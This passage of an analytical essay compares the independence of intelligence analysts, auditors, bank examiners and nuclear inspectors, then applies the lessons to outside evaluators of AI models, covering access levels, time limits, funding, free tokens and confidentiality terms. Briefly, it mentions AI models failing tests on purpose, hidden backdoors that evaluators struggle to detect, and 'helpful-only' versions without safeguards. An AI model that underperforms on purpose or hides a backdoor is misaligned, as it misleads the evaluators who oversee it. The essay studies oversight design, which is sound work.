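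In May Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, and moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own office's building. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence and that the move would let her hold the council to account directly. Critics, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence of misconduct, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

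Besides the timing, the critics' case rests on emails that became public later that month. They show that Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked the council to rewrite its analysis so that nobody could use it against her or the president. He also wanted it to say more about the previous administration's border policies, which his defenders considered a legitimate request for context. The emails document a politically motivated attempt to influence the analysis, something the Iraq inquiries never found. They also show that the analysts resisted, and the council kept its main conclusion. The emails do not prove that Gabbard dismissed Collins and Langan-Riekhof because of that assessment.

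The second case concerned Iran. After American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said they had obliterated them. A preliminary DIA assessment, which its analysts had marked as low confidence, suggested the strikes had set Iran's programme back only a few months. The administration dismissed the assessment, and the CIA's director said newer intelligence pointed to severe damage that would take years to repair. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the DIA's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in him but gave no details. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

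The evidence about the motive is weaker here. Hegseth removed two senior naval officers at about the same time, neither of whom had worked on the Iran assessment, and had already dismissed many other commanders. Analysts made the DIA's early estimate within days of the strikes, so it could also have been wrong without Kruse having done anything improper.

Such dismissals may affect the analysts who remain, whatever the real motive was. An analyst who thinks it only 50% likely that Kruse lost his job over the Iran assessment may still soften a finding that the White House would dislike, particularly if the softer wording is defensible. A leader who dismisses intelligence chiefs for some other reason therefore has to explain that reason convincingly if he wants the remaining analysts to stay candid.

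The council already reported to the Director of National Intelligence, so the move did not change its place in the chain of command. But it put the council's staff in the same building as a political appointee and farther from the CIA's analysts, on whom they relied for much of their expertise. Gabbard could have used the move to give the council better guidance, as Gates hoped to do for the CIA, but she presented it as a way to supervise the council more closely.

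### The problem of studying failures

Governments appoint commissions to investigate disasters, not to find out why an estimate was right, so nobody knows how often the conditions found in 2002 were also present when analysts did well.

According to the WMD Commission's figures, 17% of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said in April 2004 that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's whole analytic directorate the figure was 23%, so the complaint was less common than average in the unit at the centre of the Iraq failure. The survey took place after the failure had become public, and managers may have become more tolerant by then. Still, an investigator who had surveyed only the weapons centre could easily have mistaken this ordinary problem for the cause of the failure.

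One remedy is to compare many governments over a long period, including the confrontations that went well for them. The political scientist Tyler Jost did this in *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost, 2024) to find out why some leaders start international crises that end badly for them even though their officials had information that might have warned them.

### Jost's three kinds of institution

Jost studies the rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers inform a leader. In what he calls integrated institutions, these officials sit on the bodies that advise the leader, and their departments can see and challenge one another's information. In siloed institutions, each department can report to the leader but cannot check the others' information. In fragmented institutions, the leader decides largely without the bureaucracy.

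The last two designs lead to different mistakes. A leader with siloed advisers gets plenty of information, but some of it is wrong and nobody can tell him so. A leader with fragmented institutions gets too little information. His officials also stop looking for it or building expertise, because nothing they learn will affect his decisions. Kent feared something similar, but Jost attributes it to the rules of the system rather than to one leader's stubbornness.

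He tested the theory with a data set covering 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. By his count, states failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the crises they started. In the book's *Introduction*, he reports that states with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than other states to start crises in which they failed to achieve their main objectives. He also found that nearly two in five leaders changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. These changes make it less likely that the results simply reflect lasting differences between countries or the personality a leader brings to the job.

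Jost then compared crises within the same country under different institutions. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* covers three Chinese cases. In 1962, when China feared an invasion by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, Mao Zedong had integrated institutions and judged the situation well. By 1969 he distrusted the party's bureaucracy and had cut himself off from it. That year he had Chinese troops ambush Soviet forces on the border, expecting this to make Moscow ease tensions. Chinese diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, but their doubts did not affect his decision. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China's leaders had siloed institutions and, Jost argues, miscalculated again.

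The democracies in the book show a similar pattern. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, set up military outposts in territory disputed with China because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that the army couldn't hold them, and India lost the war that followed in 1962. After India created a National Security Council in the late 1990s, its leaders did better in the 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan. In several war games run by US officials, bombing did not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. President Johnson, who had moved much of his decision-making from the National Security Council to informal lunches, escalated the war in 1965 anyway.

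Pakistan shows why access to the leader isn't enough. In the 1990s its diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers could all brief the prime minister through a cabinet committee, but they had few ways to share information with one another beforehand. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir, expecting a mild diplomatic response, though Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to accept the incursion. According to *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of Jost's book, Jost argues that Sharif had no institutional means of testing what the military told him.

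### Why leaders choose worse advice

Many leaders avoid integrated institutions, even though these may give them better information. Jost argues that they do so because well-informed officials are also dangerous. In a dictatorship, such officials might overthrow the leader, as Egorov and Sonin's competent vizier might. In a democracy, they can embarrass the leader in front of legislators and voters, so the argument also applies to leaders who have no reason to fear a coup.

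Leaders who feel threatened by the bureaucracy restrict what it can learn or say. Jost expects leaders whose survival depends on domestic affairs to choose fragmented institutions, since they need less advice about foreign countries. Those who face serious threats from abroad tend to choose siloed institutions, which give them some information without letting officials combine against them. Mastro thinks President Trump fits the first description because of his domestic focus and distrust of the bureaucracy, and that he therefore risks miscalculating in a crisis. This is a prediction from the theory. The dismissals of 2025 show how Trump treated his advisers, but they don't test the prediction because they don't show how well he judged a crisis afterwards.

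### How far the comparison reaches

Jost's data include successes as well as failures, so they avoid the main weakness of the inquiries. But leaders choose their institutions, and the reasons for their choice may also affect how their crises turn out. A leader who feels politically secure at home may choose integrated institutions and also be free to back down from a confrontation he cannot win. One who cares mostly about domestic policy may choose fragmented institutions and also pay too little attention to foreign affairs. Mastro notes that in Jost's data, allies of the United States were more likely to have integrated institutions. They may also do better in crises because they have American support. Statistical adjustments can reduce these problems only for differences that a researcher has measured.

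Failure is also an imperfect sign of miscalculation. A leader who correctly believes he has a 40% chance of success may start a crisis because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and he will probably fail. Jost's case studies use archives and interviews to reconstruct what leaders expected, so they can show, as outcomes alone cannot, that Nehru and Mao were mistaken about their opponents.

Good advice can lower a government's failure rate in crises without making it any better at managing them. Suppose a leader considers ten confrontations, six of which would fail. If his advisers talk him out of four of the failures, he starts six confrontations and fails in two, so his failure rate falls from 60% to 33%. Most of the benefit comes from confrontations that never happened, which historians have much less reason to study.

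Mastro mainly objects that the book treats officials' information as clearer than it usually is. Officials may be badly informed too, and different departments may read the same evidence differently. Even when officials are right, a leader may interpret what they tell him to fit what he already believes. Jost uses his cases to argue that officials had the information the leader needed, but historians can identify the correct warning more easily than a leader who heard it alongside several wrong ones.

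Iraq fits Jost's theory in part. The agencies did not share what they knew about Curveball and the other fabricator, so the people who might have objected had no chance to, as one would expect when departments work in silos. But the Energy Department's experts saw the evidence about the tubes and put their disagreement with the CIA on record. They still endorsed the conclusion because they shared the belief that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Jost thinks departments check one another because they see the world differently, but most of them agreed on the most important question about Iraq.

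## What do audits and resident inspectors show?

The law requires a public company to hire an auditor to check its accounts. The auditor does this for investors and lenders, who will never see the books themselves, but the company chooses and pays her. Investors have little say in whether she is hired again the next year, even if she finds something that would alarm them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

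Government inspectors don't have this problem, because the organisations they inspect neither choose nor pay them. But some of them work inside the same bank or power station for years.

### What an auditor stands to lose

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, defined the quality of an audit in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) as the probability that the auditor both finds a problem and reports it. An auditor who knows a company well will find more of its problems but may also have more to lose by reporting them. If such an auditor finds 80% of serious problems and reports half of those, investors learn of 40%. They would learn of 45% from a newcomer who finds only 50% but reports 90% of those.

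In another paper that year, DeAngelo explained what the auditor has to lose. Suppose any new auditor would have to spend $150,000 learning how a company keeps its books, and the change would cost the company another $50,000 in disruption. The current auditor can then earn up to $200,000 above her costs over the coming years before the company would save money by replacing her. If she reports something the managers want to hide, they may dismiss her, and she loses that money. DeAngelo thought these later profits threaten auditors' independence, and that regulators were wrong to blame the low first-year fees auditors often charge to win them.

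Having other clients to lose can keep an auditor honest. If an auditor who hides the problem has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed and losing all her clients, then with 50 clients like this one she risks an expected loss of $1 million to protect $200,000. With only five clients the expected loss is $100,000, so she gains by keeping quiet. This is the same condition as in Tirole's model, where an examiner stays honest only if honesty pays at least as well as collusion.

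DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more trustworthy. But Arthur Andersen, one of the largest in the world, approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, while earning millions from it in consulting fees. A firm with thousands of clients may have good reason to protect its reputation, but the partner in charge of one big client may care more about keeping that client.

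Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because two agencies can rate the same company when the company pays only one of them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

DeAngelo's auditor knows what she is doing, but Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that auditors often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They called the process moral seduction. For example, an auditor may accept a company's slightly optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills. The next year the estimate is a little more optimistic, and she compares it with the one she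 has already approved. After five years she may be defending a figure she would have rejected at the start, without ever having decided to mislead anyone.

Duflo and colleagues cite earlier articles by Bazerman and others as suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If this is right, penalties for fraud will do little, because they deter only people who know they are committing it. Duflo and colleagues saw their own experiment partly as a test of whether such ties could withstand a change in incentives.

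### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules looked strict on paper because the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

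Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit results were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the plants that gave a figure had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore paid too little to have taken all the measurements they reported.

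Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever she reported. Staff from engineering colleges then re-checked a random fifth of the readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

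In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, measured against the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Late that year the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

Under the old system, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks on those last visits found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range just below it. The auditors had evidently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

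The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants just inside the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

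The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also had the most to lose from accurate reports. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

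The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. Much of the estimated reduction in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had bad records. They also tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

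### What the experiment could not separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately. So the experiment can't show which mattered most, or whether any would have worked alone.

Duflo and colleagues doubted that any one of the reforms would work without the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win work, and re-checks would be a weak deterrent. If a fund paid the auditors but nobody re-checked their readings, auditors could take both the fee and a bribe. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even auditors whom nobody could dismiss would have a reason to invent readings.

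The bonus for accuracy came later, so its effect is easier to see. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests that the auditors had still been under-reporting pollution, even though the plants no longer chose or paid them. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time may explain the jump.

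The Gujarat experiment is a better test of DeAngelo's argument than of moral seduction. An auditor who reports a measurement she never took knows she is lying, and most of the lying stopped when it no longer paid. The experiment provides less evidence about judgments that an auditor could sincerely get wrong, because it dealt with pollution, which a second person can measure again ten days later.

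According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator adopted the reforms across the state in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random so that officials cannot choose them either. The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This resembles the first half of the Gujarat package. Unless someone also re-checks the assessors' work, the Gujarat experiment gives only limited support for expecting the same results.

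### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that supervises the largest Wall Street banks, has stationed examiners inside them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to find out why it had missed so much. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on the condition that he keep the results secret. Beim got this access partly because he was advising the New York Fed privately and not writing for outside readers.

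After interviewing dozens of employees, Beim concluded that the New York Fed's own culture was its biggest obstacle. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened their findings by pushing for consensus. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) quotes his report as saying that a number of people thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks". According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), a footnote quotes one supervisor who had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job". Officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA represents small banks, which have long complained that the Fed favours the big ones.

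These examiners already had most of the independence that the Gujarat reforms gave auditors, since no bank could choose, pay or remove them. Beim's account suggests that their findings were weakened mainly on the way up through their own organisation, a problem that some CIA analysts also reported and that changing who paid the examiners would not have fixed.

Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine the bank Goldman Sachs, later said that the Fed fired her for behaving as Beim had advised. She had concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published stories based on many hours of meetings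 she had secretly recorded. In the recordings, supervisors discussed their doubts about a Goldman deal among themselves but raised them cautiously with the bank.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her entirely because of her performance. A judge had already dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial. The recordings are good evidence of how supervisors spoke to one another and to Goldman, but they can't settle whether she was right about the policy. That depended partly on whether the documents Goldman did have counted as a policy, and experienced examiners could disagree about that in good faith.

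Another case suggests that supervisors could fail to follow up a warning even from their own colleagues. National Review, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports an inspector general's finding that in 2009 a team of experts from across the Federal Reserve System recommended a full examination of a JPMorgan Chase office, but the New York Fed never carried it out. Traders in that office later made the disastrous bets known as the "London Whale" trades. The New York Fed may have been deferring to the bank, or it may have lacked the time or staff.

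The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* criticises Beim for treating capture as a management problem and missing its causes. The foundation, a conservative research organisation, wants the Fed to stop regulating banks. The criticism has some merit, because telling examiners to be brave does little if their promotion still depends on bosses who want consensus. Beim also interviewed people who already knew that supervision had failed, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked from a distance. His review shows that being inside the banks did not make supervisors forceful, but it can't show that they would have done better outside.

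Anthropic has compared its arrangement for embedded evaluators with bank supervision, but Anthropic can end an evaluator's access, and a bank cannot end an examiner's.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried inspecting plants both from a distance and on site. Until the late 1970s, its inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by Congress's audit office, found that they had spent only about a quarter of their time at plants. They used much of that time to read records instead of watching people work or taking their own measurements.

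In 1978, after a pilot programme, the NRC sent 20 inspectors to live near individual plants and work in them full time. The accident at Three Mile Island the following year sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts.

Residents can see a repair while it is happening and reach the control room soon after a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. They can also connect faults that look minor on their own. Some residents told GAO that after a couple of years at a plant, they began to see patterns in isolated deficiencies they had noted early on, which led them to deeper problems. For example, a resident who sees a fifth badly labelled valve may start to ask who trains the maintenance crew, whereas a visitor who sees only one will just report it.

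This is the inspectors' own account of their work, and GAO did not choose the 21 residents it interviewed at random. It also did not compare how many faults inspectors found at similar plants with and without residents. Having resident inspectors does not guarantee that serious damage is found early. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor. The damage had developed over several years while the plant had resident inspectors.

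The NRC tries to keep resident inspectors close to the plant but distant from the people who run it. The inspectors live in the surrounding community, but the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) says the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationship with staff or contractors. They report to a regional office, much as Kent's analysts were to report to a separate agency while talking to policymakers every day.

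An early NRC manual, reprinted with GAO's report, told supervisors how to recognise a resident inspector who was losing objectivity. Signs included passing on what the company said without checking it and reacting protectively when the NRC criticised the plant. The manual defined objectivity as freedom from antagonism as well as partiality, so an inspector who had come to despise the company would not be objective either. It told supervisors to look for patterns of behaviour rather than judge an inspector on one incident.

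### How long should an examiner stay?

The NRC first limited resident inspectors to three years at a plant and raised the limit to five in 1981. By the time GAO studied the rule, the NRC had not enforced it because it lacked the money to cover inspectors' moves. Residents said they needed one to two years to know a plant thoroughly because US plants did not follow a standard design, so an inspector on a five-year tour would spend 20% to 40% of it still learning the plant.

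Requiring inspectors to move also led some to leave. When the NRC began ordering regional inspectors to live at plants, annual turnover among reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%, and each replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training. GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them. Of the 32 inspectors posted in the programme's first year, 14 had voluntarily taken other NRC jobs, nine had retired or resigned, and nine were still at their original plants.

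GAO also argued that the NRC had not found loss of objectivity to be a significant problem, though it admitted that the NRC's tests for it were limited. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator said it had identified no case of lost objectivity. Neither record is strong evidence that long stays are safe, because an agency that rarely tests for a problem will rarely find it.

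Instead of forcing residents to move, some NRC regional offices changed their supervisors every three years, sent supervisors to the plant every month or lent residents to another plant for two weeks. Most of the residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary exchanges. One explained that judging whether a plant is clean enough is subjective, and that seeing other plants gave an inspector something to compare it with. The NRC still sends residents to other sites. A manual it issued in June 2026 requires residents at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". Inspectors lose very little knowledge of their home plant in a week away, and the visit addresses the gradual shift in standards that Moore and his co-authors described.

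The NRC later settled on a seven-year limit. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (September 2025) raised it to ten because the agency was having trouble filling the posts. The change gives residents up to three more years to grow familiar with a plant. The commissioners asked staff to assess later how this and other changes had affected recruitment and retention, but not how they had affected objectivity. NRC staff have also proposed changes to reactor inspections that would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, leaving residents less time to inspect their plants.

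Researchers have studied tenure more closely in company audits, and most of their results suggest that experience helps. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared US companies by how long they had kept the same audit firm. The accounts were of lower quality when the firm had been there two or three years than when it had been there four to eight, and quality did not decline after nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and found no increase after long tenure.

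Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit partners in Australia who had served the same client for many years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Changing the partner may break the personal tie while preserving much of the firm's knowledge of the client, which lies partly in its files and staff. US law has required lead partners to rotate since 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change the whole audit firm periodically, but Congress did not agree.

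None of these researchers could assign auditors to clients for different lengths of time. An auditor who distrusts a client may resign, and a company that plans to falsify its accounts may first look for a new auditor. Lasting relationships will then tend to involve honest companies, which makes long tenure look better than it is. The results are good evidence that new auditors miss things, but they give weaker support to the idea that familiarity is harmless.

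Rotation also does little if the next examiner faces the same incentives. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep auditors honest, because an auditor who had to leave one plant still needed work from other plants, and a reputation for leniency helped her get it. In banking, if examiners really can be captured within three weeks, a new one may learn deference from her colleagues long before a rotation limit forces her to leave.

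Koivula and Tlaie want a common fund to assign and pay AI assessors, and they want the assessors to rotate after a set period. The fund would remove an assessor's financial reason to please a particular company, so rotation would mainly guard against friendship, hopes of a job there and a gradual shift in standards. A new assessor might also find what the last one missed, but would need time to learn how the company works.

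## What ties outside evaluators to AI companies?

OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio, a nonprofit, test the Astra model's biology capabilities for five business days before the model's release in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) takes these details from SecureBio's disclosure, in which the nonprofit also said that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

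According to NPR, no law requires AI developers to use outside evaluators, so an evaluator has access only as long as the company allows it.

### What an evaluator needs

To find dangers before a model is released, evaluators have to test it while it exists only on the company's servers. They also need versions without safeguards. A finished model may fail to explain how to grow a pathogen because it lacks the information, or because its training or a filter blocks the answer. If someone later finds a way around the safeguards, people will be protected only if the model lacks the information. Companies can give evaluators "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, and can switch off the filters.

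Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, also help because they can reveal that a model failed a test on purpose.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its responses, which sometimes include its reasoning. Grey-box access lets her see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and retrain it on her own examples. White-box access lets her examine and alter all of its internal workings.

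If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 500 times has only a 39% chance of seeing it. She needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If she can see the model's probabilities, she can estimate how likely a particular answer is even if it never appears. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce missed dangers in this way. They also expect more time and information to reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat surprising tests and learn how the company will deploy the model. A model that can break into a computer during a test may pose less danger if the released product has no tools for doing so.

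Evaluators also need to know which dangerous subjects the training data covered and what the company's own tests found. To judge the company as well as the model, they have to read internal records and interview staff. A written policy may require a safety review before every release, but an outsider can't tell from the policy whether a review has ever delayed a release.

One kind of access can't always replace another. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. For two models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in 2025, the outside evaluators had about a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at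 least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities might work out details of its design, and if her notes on defeating its filters leaked, they would help attackers. Evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and borrowing precautions from other industries. They also think grey-box access is already feasible. They may be right, but outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from openly published models.

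A company has reason to be more cautious than the public would like, even if it has nothing to hide. It would suffer most of the damage from a leak, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a danger that evaluators missed.

### The tests of GPT-4

ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 for signs that the model could acquire resources and act on its own. OpenAI did not let the team retrain the model or test the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the safety document it published with GPT-4 that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risks. In 2023 many people mistook this early test for an audit.

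ARC Evals later became a separate nonprofit called METR. To correct the public's impression that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude, METR wrote that it had not, and that it had not provided "meaningful oversight". It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered all of it, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. The team was in effect an adviser that could have told OpenAI about anything alarming, but it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found.

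### Keeping access

METR still needs a company's cooperation for nearly all its assessments. It worked with developers on 19 of the 22 assessments it lists on its website. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run.

In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor with 50 clients can do without any one of them. An evaluator of the most advanced models has only a few companies to work with, and each can read what she published about the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

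An evaluator who wants to be invited back may change her work before anyone complains. She may leave out a test that she expects the company to resist, or describe a failure as "an area for improvement". She may also demand more proof for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than it had in its earlier evaluations. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgments. It let companies withdraw without public notice and was fairly slow to object to redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.

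METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but an evaluator who does so only when the claims are unflattering to the company will write a more favorable report than her evidence supports. The leader who sent back only the reports he disliked created the same bias. METR's disclosure at least lets readers account for this possible bias, and few government advisers have made a similar disclosure.

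Concern for their reputation discourages evaluators from being lenient, as it can with auditors. But a company gains most from an evaluator who is famous for candour and lenient only towards that company.

### Free computing

Testing a model thoroughly can take a lot of computing power, which AI companies often provide for free. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Companies measure and charge for the use of their models in tokens, which are fragments of text.

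Suppose an evaluator spends $5 million a year and also uses free tokens from AI companies, which would cost $2 million at list prices. If the companies stopped providing the tokens, she would have to raise 40% more money or do less work, even though she has never taken money from them. Supplying the tokens might cost the companies only $800,000. In the earlier example based on Tirole's model, favours were worth less than half as much to the inspector as they cost the giver, but tokens can be worth more to an evaluator than they cost the company. This makes them an unusually cheap way to win goodwill, whether or not a company intends that.

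Free tokens can also affect which models evaluators study. A company that doesn't provide them may get less scrutiny than one that does, because its models cost more to study.

NPR quotes a METR report as saying that METR's free use of companies' products and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

### Fees

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. The company says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor whose fee is the same whatever she finds may still expect to lose the next contract if her report is harsh. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues raise this objection in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and want the industry to develop other ways of paying assessors before it grows much larger.

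Evaluators disagree about whether to accept fees. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments and relies mainly on donations, though it won't take them from employees of the leading AI companies. Its donors presumably want accurate reports, which gives METR a reason to be candid that a company's fee would not. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks companies to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates.

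Apollo's policy has a practical advantage, because donors may be unwilling to fund all the testing the industry needs. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even a limited audit of one AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so $5 million would pay for 8 to 16 audits. METR's supporters include several foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which pools large philanthropic gifts. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose.

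An evaluator may also have other business with an AI company to protect. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators Anthropic agreed to embed in September 2026, has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses.

Readers can take an evaluator's funding into account only if they know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about its role. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission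 to tell the contributors. None of this shows that the score was wrong.

### Confidentiality

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors. Assessors must submit any publication based on their work to OpenAI for written approval, and the company says it checks for confidential material and factual accuracy. Its definition of confidential information includes the contract's terms, so an assessor may need OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

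Such terms can shape an evaluator's work even before anyone cuts text from her report. If she has a week to spend, she may choose a test whose results she expects to publish over one whose results would probably stay secret. The terms also make her silence hard to interpret, because she may have found nothing or something the company considers confidential.

Confidentiality can also weaken checks inside an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about work on an unreleased model, including which company made it, and that they refer to the model by codename. This reduces the risk of leaks and reassures companies. But a researcher who has seen a similar flaw in another company's model can't point it out to her colleagues if she doesn't know what they are testing. The agencies that failed to share their doubts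 about Curveball had a similar problem.

### Staff and shares

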